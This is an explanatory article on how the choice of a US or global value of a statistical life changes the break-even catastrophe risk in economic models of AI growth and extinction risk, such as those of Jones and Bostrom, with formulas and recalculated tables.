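# How US and Global Values of a Life Change the Conclusions of AI Growth-Risk Models

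## What do these models compare, and where does the price of a life enter?

Growth-risk models are economic models that weigh what advanced AI could add to living standards and health against the chance of a catastrophe, which in most of them is the death of everyone alive. Their main tool comes from the cost-benefit analysis of public policy. To help governments decide whether a safer road or a cleaner power station is worth its cost, economists put a money value on small changes in people's risk of dying. Growth-risk models apply that value to a much larger risk.

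In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) supposed that AI could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent the United States has averaged for the past 150 years, but that using it might also end humanity. He modeled when people should keep using AI and when they should stop. Jones did not claim to know the inputs (the paper calls its extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent a year "completely made up") and used the model to find out which assumptions most affect the answer. One of them is the monetary value of a life, which Jones took from the United States, where the usual figure is about $10 million.

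### Three entries in a ledger

The benefits of going ahead are consumption gains and averted deaths. Consumption gains are the extra goods and services that people could use each year in a richer economy. Averted deaths are deaths from ordinary causes, such as cancer and heart disease, that AI-driven medicine would prevent or postpone. The harm is catastrophe deaths, which are the deaths in an AI disaster, weighted by the probability of the disaster.

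Jones's simplest model includes only consumption gains and deaths from catastrophe. A richer version adds medical advances, so successful AI can also cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In this version, all of the catastrophe risk occurs once, when AI is adopted.

Consumption is measured in dollars and the other two quantities are measured in lives, so adding them together requires a rate for converting one into the other. Some authors do without this rate, but they give something up by doing so.

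Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) measures outcomes in years of life and uses no dollar values. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that AI-driven medicine would extend this to about 1,400 by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the AI kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. This threshold is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe above which going ahead has negative expected value. With 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk is one third. The paper also accounts for quality of life by giving each year a quality weight, which someone has to choose.

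The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead measures the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately, without converting one into the other. Gan models an AI lab that divides its computing power among paying customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In Gan's calibrated scenario, doing safety research first and catching up on development afterwards leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe (here an irreversible loss of human control), compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services under this policy. Readers have to supply their own conversion to decide whether the added safety is worth that loss, and the decision is much harder when the risk is small and the gains are large.

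Jones puts everything into one sum, and so needs the conversion rate.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that together prevent one expected death. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. On average, one of them would die without the payment, so the VSL in this group is the $10 million they would pay together to prevent that death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives a similar example, in which 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, and the total is again $10 million.

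Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, define the VSL as the rate at which a person would swap spending money for a small change in their own chance of dying. It is not what anyone in either group would pay to escape certain death, or an official's judgment of what they are worth. Someone on a tenth of the income will offer fewer dollars for the same safety because food and rent come first, so the lower figure does not measure how much they want to live.

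Economists estimate the rate either from behaviour, mainly the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs, or from surveys that ask people whether they would pay a given price to reduce a hypothetical risk. The results differ by method, country and year. The $10 million figure is a round number, and the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million.

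The definition covers only small changes in risk. EPA describes its regulations as typically changing a person's risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), applies the $10 million to a 1 percent risk, ten times the top of that range. This gives a willingness to pay of $100,000 per American, which is more than a year of GDP per person. It is unclear whether people would trade money for safety at the same rate when the risk is so much larger than those economists measured, or when the disaster would kill everyone at once.

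### A whole life and one year of it

Jones's papers use two easily confused ratios. Both express the value of life as a multiple of consumption, which makes it comparable across people and periods with different incomes.

The life-to-consumption ratio, *k*, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption. In the 2025 paper, Jones divides $10 million by US consumption per person of about $56,000 and gets roughly 180, which means the remaining life of an average American of about 40 is worth some 180 years of consumption.

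The value of a life-year applies the same idea to one year of life. Jones's 2023 paper starts from the same $10 million and the same 40-year-old with 40 more years to live, which works out to $250,000 a year if spread evenly. Consumption per person in that paper is about $40,000, so one year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because most of what people buy is worth more to them than it costs. The last dollar they spend, which buys the least important thing, sets the exchange rate between dollars and life.

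The two ratios ought to differ by a factor of 40, the number of years left, and with the published figures they don't quite: 6 times 40 is 240. The gap comes from the consumption figures. Divide $250,000 by $56,000 instead of $40,000 and a life-year is worth about 4.5 years of consumption, and 40 of those make 180. (The even split is a simplification too. If people care less about distant years than about near ones, each near year has to be worth more than $250,000 for the total to reach $10 million. Robinson and colleagues note that analysts usually derive the life-year figure from the VSL because few studies measure it directly.)

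The life-year is the handier unit for medicine, since averting a death really means postponing it, and ten extra years at 80 are not the same gain as sixty extra years at 20. It is also the number that does the work in Jones's simplest model. Running the AI for one more year brings growth *g* and a chance *δ* of losing everything, and the extra year is worth having as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a life-year in years of consumption. With *v* at 6 and growth at 10 percent, the AI is worth running only while the annual risk stays below about 1.7 percent. The size of the population drops out, because everyone shares in the growth and everyone faces the loss. The dollar drops out as well. What remains of the $10 million is its ratio to consumption.

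### Curvature

An extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one, as Jones remarks in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Economists express this with a utility function, a curve that translates consumption into well-being and flattens as consumption rises. Its curvature, written *γ*, measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar shrinks. When *γ* equals 1, the curve is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and well-being can grow without limit. When *γ* is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

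Jones's function for *γ* above 1 is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

with the utility of being dead set at zero. The second term is negative and shrinks towards nothing as consumption *c* grows, so the constant *ū* is the ceiling. It also determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Nothing in the theory of growth tells anyone how large it should be, and this is the exact place where the price of a life enters. Jones picks whatever *ū* makes a year of present-day American life worth six years of consumption.

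If today's US consumption counts as 1 and *γ* = 2, a year of life at today's standard of living has a utility of *ū* − 1. That has to equal 6, so *ū* is 7, which is also the utility of a year with infinite consumption. The wealth AI creates could therefore improve a year of life by at most one sixth. With logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), a 55-fold rise in consumption takes a year from 6 to 10, and further growth keeps adding to it. This is why, at an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, the risk that Jones's simplest model justifies falls from about one in three to 4 percent when *γ* goes from 1 to 2.

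Extra years of life are not subject to this ceiling. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first if people live it equally well and do not discount it, so averting deaths can outweigh a large risk of catastrophe even when more wealth would add little value. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as being "in the same units".

### Whose price?

An AI disaster would kill people in every country, and a cure for cancer could in principle reach people everywhere. Most of these people are not American and could not pay as much for safety as Americans would. According to Robinson and colleagues, the average US resident is willing to pay nearly $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which would be much or all of a person's yearly income in lower-income countries. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, an OECD review, puts the average value of a life at about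 $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries.

There are three ways to set the price of a life. A uniform value applies one dollar figure to every life in the world. The simplest choice is the US figure, though a global average would also work. An income-scaled value adjusts the figure to each country's income using an income elasticity, which is the percentage by which the value of a life rises when income rises by one percent. An equity-weighted value multiplies what people in each country would pay by an equity weight, which counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person.

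The price of a life affects both the loss from an AI catastrophe and the gain from longer lives, so the verdict on AI need not change much even though that price differs by a factor of seven or more between rich and poor countries. In an invented example, an American with 40 years left would lose a remaining life worth $10 million in a catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, AI medicine would add ten years worth $250,000 each, or $2.5 million, and higher consumption would add another $1 million. With total gains of $3.5 million, the break-even risk is 3.5 / (10 + 3.5), or about 26 percent.

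If the price of a life is cut to a tenth, the loss in a catastrophe falls to $1 million, which makes the gamble look better. The value of the ten extra years falls to $250,000, which makes it look worse. The consumption gains might stay at $1 million, and would then count for much more relative to the other two amounts. But if the lower price belongs to someone who also consumes a tenth as much, the same percentage growth is worth only about $100,000 to that person, and all three amounts fall by the same proportion. The price of a life alone therefore does not determine whether the break-even risk rises, falls or stays the same.

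## What stays the same when one value prices both kinds of death?

A short formula shows which parts of the verdict depend on the price of a life. Suppose that *N* people are alive and that AI either kills all of them, with probability *p*, or succeeds. Success averts *L* lives' worth of ordinary deaths and adds consumption worth *G* dollars in total. A life's worth here means the remaining life of an average person. If that person has 40 years left, a treatment that gives someone ten extra years averts a quarter of a death. With *V* as the value of a life, going ahead has positive expected value when

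(1 − *p*)(*VL* + *G*) > *pVN*.

On the left is the gain from success multiplied by its probability, and on the right is the loss in a catastrophe multiplied by its probability. Both take a world without the AI as their starting point, in which people live out their ordinary remaining years. (Multiplying *p* by *N* also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten, which, as Jones concedes, goes against many people's instincts.)

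Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*VN* gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) < *L*/*N* + (*G*/*V*)/*N*.

The left side is now the odds of catastrophe. A 20 percent risk means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The break-even risk equals the break-even odds divided by one plus those odds.

*V* appears only once, in the denominator under *G*. The term for medicine, *L*/*N*, divides one number of lives by another, so it doesn't depend on *V*. If AI brought better medicine but no extra consumption, the break-even risk would be the same whether a life is valued at $1 million or $10 million.

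INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations estimates, puts the world's population at 8.3 billion. Suppose that AI would avert 830 million deaths. At $10 million a life, the gain would be $8.3 quadrillion and a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost $83 quadrillion. At $1 million, the gain would be $830 trillion and the cost $8.3 quadrillion. The gain is a tenth of the cost at both values, so the break-even odds of catastrophe are 1 to 10, a risk of 9 percent. The value of a life would also cancel if the catastrophe killed only half of humanity, although the break-even odds would double.

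The break-even risk does depend on the value of a life if success also raises consumption. If everyone gained extra consumption worth $1 million over their lifetime, the break-even risk would be 17 percent with lives valued at $10 million and 52 percent with lives valued at $1 million.

### The same formula per person

The formula is easier to use for one average person. Write *ℓ* for *L*/*N*, the gain in lives per head, and *B* for the consumption gain per head, measured in years of present consumption. With *k* as the life-to-consumption ratio, the break-even odds are then

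*ℓ* + *B*/*k*.

The break-even risk no longer depends on dollar amounts or the level of income, so two people with the same *ℓ*, *B* and *k* have the same break-even risk, even if one consumes ten times as much as the other.

The American in the earlier example had 40 years left and stood to gain ten more, so *ℓ* is 0.25. The consumption gain of $1 million was a tenth of the value of their life, so *B*/*k* is 0.1. The break-even odds are the sum, 0.35, which corresponds to the earlier break-even risk of 26 percent. Without the consumption gain, the odds would be 0.25 and the break-even risk 20 percent, whatever the value of a life.

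Raising the value of a life shrinks *B*/*k* towards zero but does not change *ℓ*, so no value of a life can bring this person's break-even risk below 20 percent. Someone who thinks it should be lower has to dispute the ten extra years, or the use of one value for both kinds of death.

Jones has an example with the same structure. *N* people are born each year, each lives for *LE* years, and each year of life has a constant utility *u*(*c*). With a probability *δ* of extinction and no discounting of the future, total welfare is (1 − *δ*) × *N* × *LE* × *u*(*c*). If AI doubles life expectancy, going ahead is worthwhile at any risk up to 50 percent. The price of a life would determine *u*(*c*), but *u*(*c*) multiplies welfare with and without AI, so it has no effect on the choice. In the notation above, *ℓ* is 1 and the break-even odds are even. (This version includes future generations, and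 the doubled lifespans double the population.)

### A model with no dollars in it

In Bostrom's model of whether to launch superintelligence now or never, the cancellation is complete. The model counts only years of life, so *G* is zero and there is no *V* to choose. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom attacks the model for leaving out future generations.

Going from 40 years to 1,400 is a gain of 1,360, and a failed launch costs the 40. With *x* as the probability that everyone dies, launching is worthwhile if

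(1 − *x*) × 1,360 > *x* × 40.

The break-even odds are 1,360/40, or 34 to 1. So *ℓ* is 34, because success would add 34 times the years the average person has left, and the break-even risk is 34/35, the same 97 percent as before. With 60 years instead of 1,400, *ℓ* is 0.5 and the break-even risk is 33 percent.

Both lifespans are rough estimates. Bostrom gets 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from global life expectancy (about 73) and rounding. The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant risk, the average person would live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400.

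Once *V* cancels, the break-even risk depends on *ℓ*. How much people care about distant years affects *ℓ*, but the value of a life does not. Bostrom's medium setting discounts future years at 3 percent a year. At that rate, the 40 years are worth about 18 years today and the 1,400 only about 33, so *ℓ* drops from 34 to 0.8 and the break-even risk from 97 percent to 44 percent.

Another question is whether the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although the simple model at *ℓ* = 1 treats them as indifferent. Some of his later models therefore value each extra year less than the one before, using a curve from health economics studies. The medium version of that curve, applied to undiscounted years, lowers the break-even risk for a doubled lifespan from 50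 percent to 40 percent.

Living standards come back in through quality weights. Bostrom multiplies each year of life before the launch by a weight *q*₀ and each year after it by a weight *q*₁. With *m*₀ and *m*₁ as the yearly death rates before and after, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the break-even risk in the 60-year case rises from 33 percent to 67 percent. In the 1,400-year case it rises only from 97 percent to between 98 and 99 percent, because longer life has already brought it close to 100 percent.

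A dollar value placed on a unit of quality-adjusted life would still cancel here, but the ratio *q*₁/*q*₀ does not. Choosing that ratio means deciding how much better living is worth relative to more living, as choosing *V* does when *G* is divided by *V*. The value of a life therefore still affects the break-even risk, through the quality ratio. In Jones's utility function with a curvature of 2, if a life-year is worth six years of consumption, unlimited consumption raises the utility of a year only from 6 to 7. Using 7/6 as the quality ratio puts the break-even risk in the 60-year case at 43 percent. If a life-year is worth three years of consumption, utility rises from 3 to 4, and the break-even risk is 50 percent.

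### The price of a year's delay

Much of the debate about AI is over when to launch it, and the same cancellation gives a benchmark for that. Bostrom puts ordinary deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year. Our World in Data gives 63 million for 2025. Suppose that AI would avert every one of these deaths from the day of its launch. Waiting a year then costs 62 million lives, and cutting the probability of catastrophe by some amount saves that fraction of 8.3 billion. The two are equal when the cut is 62 million divided by 8.3 billion, or roughly 0.8 percentage points. (INED's figure of 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year leads to the same place.)

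The benchmark is the same at any value of a life, because the cost of waiting and the benefit of reducing the risk both change in proportion to that value. At $10 million a life, waiting costs $620 trillion and each percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $830 trillion. At $1 million, the figures are $62 trillion and $83 trillion.

The assumption that AI would avert all deaths immediately is generous. If it averted half of them, a 0.4-point cut in risk would justify the wait. The benchmark is also a little too high if launching after the wait would still be dangerous, because people who die during the wait lose only a chance of rescue. With a 20 percent risk remaining, the required cut is about 0.6 points. A year's delay would also forgo a year of extra consumption, and counting that loss would make the result depend on *V* again.

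Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to make the launch safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the chance of disaster depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed.

Bostrom builds such progress into a model of timing, again without dollars. Safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate *r*, and the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

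(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula puts the launch a little over nine years away, when the risk has fallen to 19 percent.

This model makes waiting look more harmful than the 0.8-point benchmark does. Bostrom sets the death rate before launch at a constant 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, to give people an average of 40 years left. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting, over three times the number implied by his figure of 170,000 a day. Real death rates start low and climb with age, so a population can have an average of 40 years left and still lose less than 1 percent this year. With the actual rate of 0.77 percent, the same formula delays the launch by about twenty years, until the risk is 6 percent. The right answer for people alive today probably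 lies between these two results, since their death rate will rise as they age.

So the choice of death rate can double the wait, while the price of a life has no effect on it.

### When the unit differs

The cancellation depends on counting both kinds of death in the same unit, either deaths or life-years. The choice of unit matters because ordinary deaths occur mostly among the old, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or over, up from 17 percent in 1995.

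Take a village of 100 people with an average of 40 years left. AI medicine would postpone the deaths of ten old people by eight years each, and a catastrophe would kill all 100. Counted in deaths, the gain is 10 and the possible loss 100, so the break-even risk is 9 percent. In life-years, the gain is 80 and the possible loss 4,000, and the break-even risk is 2 percent. The price of a life cancels in both calculations, but they are answers to different questions. (Only the second one fits the definition of *L* above, in which eight extra years are a fifth of a life.)

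Now suppose that an analyst mixes the units, pricing each extra year of life at $250,000 and each catastrophe death at $10 million. The gain is $20 million and the possible loss is $1 billion, so the odds are 1 to 50. The break-even risk is again 2 percent, because $10 million happens to be 40 times $250,000 and each villager has 40 years left. If the analyst then switches to a global figure of $1 million for each catastrophe death but keeps the life-year at $250,000, the possible loss falls to $100 million and the break-even risk rises to 17 percent. The medicine and the villagers are the same, but the ratio between the two prices no longer matches the number of years each villager has left.

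The delay benchmark also depends on whether we count lives or life-years. If AI would give each person it saved ten more years, a year's wait would lose 620 million life-years, compared with 332 billion in a catastrophe. To be justified, the wait would then need to cut risk by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.8. But if everyone who reaches the launch can expect another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, an 80-year-old who dies during the wait loses as many years as a child, and the benchmark returns to about 0.8.

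### When the people differ

A value of life that is the same for everyone always cancels out of the comparison. Values that vary from person to person also cancel if both sides have the same mix of people.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 villagers have lives valued at $10 million and the other 80 have lives valued at $1 million. A catastrophe would cost $200 million plus $80 million, or $280 million. AI medicine would save the equivalent of ten lives, and the table shows how the break-even risk depends on who receives the medicine.

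| Who receives the ten lives' worth | One value for everyone | $10 million and $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two rich people's worth, eight poor people's worth | 9% | 9% |
| Rich people only | 9% | 26% |
| Poor people only | 9% | 3% |

In the top row, the medicine reaches rich and poor in proportion to their numbers. The gain is $28 million, a tenth of the possible loss, just as it would be with one value. The gain is $100 million when only the rich benefit and $10 million when only the poor do. The number of lives is ten in every case, so the difference in gains comes from the prices.

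The table follows a general rule. Each person has their own *ℓ*, which is what they stand to gain from AI medicine divided by what they stand to lose in a catastrophe. The group's break-even odds are the average of these ratios, weighted by the value of each person's life. If everyone has the same *ℓ*, the values don't affect the odds, even if they differ a hundredfold. Otherwise, changing the values moves the group's odds towards the *ℓ* of the people whose lives now count for more, but never past the highest or lowest individual *ℓ*.

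Weights unrelated to money work the same way. Bostrom argues that prioritarian weighting, which counts a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off, favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

Poor countries have younger populations, and the young can more easily wait, but Bostrom says the age difference is too small to reverse the argument. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in average remaining years of life is much narrower, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left.

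The result depends on what counts as being badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. This view gives priority to the young, who could lose the rest of their seventy years in a failed launch, so the best launch date moves significantly later. Bostrom rejects the view for a world with advanced AI. He argues that extra years seem to have little value now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove.

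Such weights can move the answer more when the individual ratios are more unequal. Suppose an 80-year-old has eight years left, a child has 75, and AI would give each of them 20 more. The 80-year-old's break-even risk is 71 percent and the child's is 21 percent, so the answer for the pair can fall anywhere between the two, depending on the weights. If AI would instead give each of them a total of 1,400 remaining years, their break-even risks are 99 percent and 95 percent, and the weights hardly matter.

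## How much does the value matter once consumption gains are counted?

The value of a life no longer cancels out when AI also makes people richer, because the formula divides the consumption gain by that value. How much this changes the conclusion depends on how large the consumption gain is relative to the medical gain. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* includes cases with and without better medicine, and its equations are simple enough to rerun with other values of a life-year.

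### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simple model, society makes one choice, the number of years *T* to keep the AI running. Consumption grows at rate *g* during those years, so it ends up *e*^(*gT*) times as high, and the chance that humanity survives them is *e*^(−*δT*). Jones compresses time to keep the problem easy. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors live at the new level of consumption forever. Another year is worth having while *δ* × *v* is below *g*, so the best moment to stop is when

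*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

Here *v* depends on consumption *c*. Richer people have more to lose, and another dollar does less for them, so a year of life comes to be worth more years of consumption. The AI's own success eventually makes it too dangerous to keep running. (For the same reason, Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble.)

With growth of 10 percent and an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, the best time to stop AI is when *v* reaches 10. The United States starts at 6. With logarithmic utility, *v* goes up by 1 each time consumption multiplies by about 2.7, so going from 6 to 10 requires a 55-fold rise in consumption. That takes 40 years, by which time the total extinction risk reaches one in three. With *γ* = 2, *v* rises linearly with consumption, so a 57 percent increase in consumption is enough. AI then runs for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With *γ*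 = 3, it runs for 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead, the AI should stop when *v* reaches 5. For Americans, *v* is already above 5, so the AI should never run under any of the three curvatures. Jones stresses how sharply the answer changes between a 1 percent and a 2 percent risk, but the optimal running time drops to zero between those two risks only because *v* starts at 6. If *v* started at 3, an AI with a 2 percent annual risk would be worth running for 20 years under logarithmic utility, with a total risk of 33 percent.

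The next table shows the total extinction risk at the best stopping time for four starting values of *v*. The row for 6 is from Jones. The other three are recalculated with his equations, and readers can check them by hand.

| Starting value of a life-year (years of consumption) | Log utility, 1% annual risk | Log utility, 2% annual risk | *γ* = 2, 1% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 12% |
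| 3 | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 6 | 33% | never run | 4% |
| 12 | never run | never run | never run |

These risks are below the break-even level. After 40 years of AI under logarithmic utility, a year of life has a utility of 10 and humanity has a 67 percent chance of having survived. Accepting the one-in-three risk of extinction therefore raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7, or about 12 percent. Society could run the AI for about 95 years, at a total risk of 61 percent, before it was worse off than if it had never begun.

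The simple model also assumes that there is no growth without AI. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, Houlden lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. The AI then adds only 8 percentage points of growth, so at a 1 percent annual risk the best time to stop comes before *v* reaches 8, rather than at 10. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. A starting value of 6 is then much closer to the point where the AI isn't worth switching on, and a modest disagreement about the value of a life-year could determine whether to use it at all.

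### A single gamble

In Jones's richer model, the one with medical advances and a single moment of risk, society adopts the AI permanently or never does. Adoption raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and the death rate either stays at 1 percent or halves. Jones adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive in every future year, with and without AI, and the break-even risk is

*δ** = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI).

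When *γ* = 2, each *U* is proportional to

(*v* + 1)/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*),

where *v* is the value of a life-year today, *g* is the growth rate, and *r* is the rate at which future years lose weight. Jones sets *r* at the death rate plus 1 percent for discounting net of births, so it is 2 percent without better medicine and 1.5 percent with it.

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the utility ceiling from the first day. The second term subtracts the utility people miss because their consumption is still finite. Faster growth can shrink the second term but does not affect the first. Lower mortality makes the first term larger, because more people are alive in each later year. The value of a life-year appears only in the first term.

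With Jones's value of 6, the first term without AI is 7/0.02, or 350, and the second is 1/0.04, or 25, which leaves a total of 325. Raising growth fivefold, to 10 percent, cuts the second term to 8.3 and adds about 17 to the total, bringing it to 341.7. The break-even risk is then 4.9 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the first term becomes 7/0.015, or 466.7. This adds another 116 to the total, bringing it to 458, and raises the break-even risk to 29.0 percent.

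For other curvatures the expression is

[*v* + 1/(*γ* − 1)]/*r* − [1/(*γ* − 1)]/[*r* + (*γ* − 1)*g*].

With *γ* = 3, Jones's break-even risks are 1.9 percent without the medical gains and 26.5 percent with them.

*Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring growth that Jones co-wrote, puts *v* at 4.87 for the US in 2006, based on a VSL of $7.4 million. The paper found little well-identified evidence for other countries, so it extrapolated from the US figure assuming logarithmic utility. The resulting 2019 values range from just under 2 in Ethiopia to 5 in the United States, with an average of 2.7 across 101 countries. Reasonable values to test are therefore 2 for a poor country and 3 for the world, along with 12 in case Jones's figure is half what it should be.

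The next table changes only *v* and keeps all of Jones's other numbers. The row for *v* = 6 is again his, and the other rows are recalculated.

| Value of a life-year | *γ* = 2, growth only | *γ* = 2, growth and halved mortality | *γ* = 3, growth only | *γ* = 3, growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8% | 34.7% | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 32.2% | 3.5% | 27.9% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 1.9% | 26.5% |
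| 12 | 2.6% | 27.2% | 1.0% | 25.8% |

In the growth-only columns, the break-even risk falls by more than three quarters as *v* rises from 2 to 12. With halved mortality, the same increase in *v* lowers it by about a fifth when *γ* = 2 and about a tenth when *γ* = 3.

Consumption gains count for less when *v* is higher, because *v* is the number of years of consumption that a year of life is worth. Raising consumption by 1 percent makes a year of life only 1/*v* percent better, which is half a percent at a value of 2 and a twelfth of a percent at 12. Extra years of life keep their value relative to the lives at stake, because both scale with *v*. The choice of *v* therefore matters much more to a case for AI based on growth than to one based on longer lives, which would hold under almost any value.

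In the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) condensed his results to three acceptable levels of risk: 33 percent with logarithmic utility, "2% or less" with a curvature of 2 or 3, and about 25 percent if AI halves mortality. (The paper's figure for growth alone at a curvature of 2 is 4 or 5 percent, depending on the model, so the second number applies to a curvature of 3, not 2.) If the value of a life-year is 2, the first number rises from 33 to 55 percent and the second from 2 to 5 percent, but the third rises only from 26.5 to 29 percent.

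### Where the 25 percent comes from

However high the value of a life-year goes, the break-even risk with halved mortality never drops below 25 percent. When *v* is very large, the shortfall in consumption hardly matters, and only the first term is left in each total. The value of life then cancels from the ratio, and the break-even risk is

1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25 percent.

Houlden gets the same figure from one person's point of view. Someone with a 1 percent chance of dying each year can expect 100 more years, but if they discount the future at 1 percent a year, those years are worth 1/0.02, or 50, to them now. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. They could gain a third of what they could lose, so the break-even odds are 1 to 3. In the general formula, *ℓ* is one third.

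The break-even risk from medicine alone does depend slightly on *v*. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the equation for *γ* = 2 would give a break-even risk of 27.1 percent at *v* = 2, 25.8 percent at 6 and 25.4 percent at 12. These figures are slightly above 25 percent because longer lives mean more people are alive later, when ordinary growth has made the world richer. At Jones's value of 6, medicine accounts for 25.8 points of the 29.0 percent break-even risk, and raising growth from 2 to 10 percent adds only about 3 points.

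The floor depends on the generous assumption that AI halves everyone's death rate on the day it is adopted. If AI cut mortality by a quarter instead, the floor would be 12.5 percent, and with *γ* = 2 the break-even risk would fall from 23 percent at a value of life of 2 to 15 percent at a value of 12. So the less the medicine achieves, the more the value of life matters. The floor also depends on the discount rate. With mortality halved, it is 12.5 percent if the discount rate is 3 percent instead of 1, and 50 percent with no discounting, as in the earlier example of doubled lifespans.

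In the other direction, a death rate of 1 percent gives people an average of 100 years to live, but Jones calculates the value of a life-year for an American with 40 years left, which corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 percent. Halving that rate lowers *r* from 3.5 to 2.25 percent and puts the floor at 36 percent, again without changing the value of a life.

The acceptable risk also depends on how additional people are counted. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster, and each additional person counts in full. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), considers an AI that raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk is 52 percent if everyone counts in full, but 8 percent in a version where additional people count for less and less as the population grows. Houlden's reading avoids this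 problem because the extra years go to someone who is already alive, although it also leaves everyone else out.

Fewer deaths can make the value of life irrelevant in the simple model as well. Jones notes there that a person's chance of surviving depends only on the sum of the extinction risk and the ordinary death rate. Houlden adds population growth while the AI is running, at a rate *n*, and the stopping rule becomes

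*v*(*c*) = *g*/(*δ* − *n*).

The extra people offset the risk one for one. Americans should never run the AI with a 2 percent annual risk when growth is its only benefit. If it also lowered the death rate by half a percentage point, the effective risk would be 1.5 percent, and the AI would be worth running until *v* rose from its starting value of 6 to 6.7. An AI that lowered the annual death rate by at least as much as its annual risk would be worth running at any value of life.

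Other benefits may work like medicine. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in *Existential Risk and Growth* that static models of this trade-off treat a world without new technology as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, further progress can lower the risk from them, for instance by speeding up the search for solutions. In Jones's equation, a steady risk of extinction from some other source would add to *r* just as the death rate does. Suppose that risk is 0.5 percent a year and a successful AI would remove it. Then *r* falls from 2.5 to 2 percent, and the break-even risk is at least 20 percent at any value of life, even with no gain in medicine.

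### Near-logarithmic utility and infinite growth

All of this changes when utility has no ceiling, or one too high for anyone to get near. Jones uses a curvature of 1.01 to approximate logarithmic utility in the richer model. He also considers a singularity, which here means that AI makes consumption infinite the day it is adopted. The table gives the break-even risks for both, with the rows other than 6 recalculated as before.

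| Value of a life-year | *γ* = 1.01, 10% growth | *γ* = 1.01, 10% growth and halved mortality | *γ* = 2, singularity | *γ* = 2, singularity and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.8% | 72.8% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 67.6% | 12.5% | 34.4% |
| 6 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 12 | 22.5% | 46.6% | 3.8% | 27.9% |

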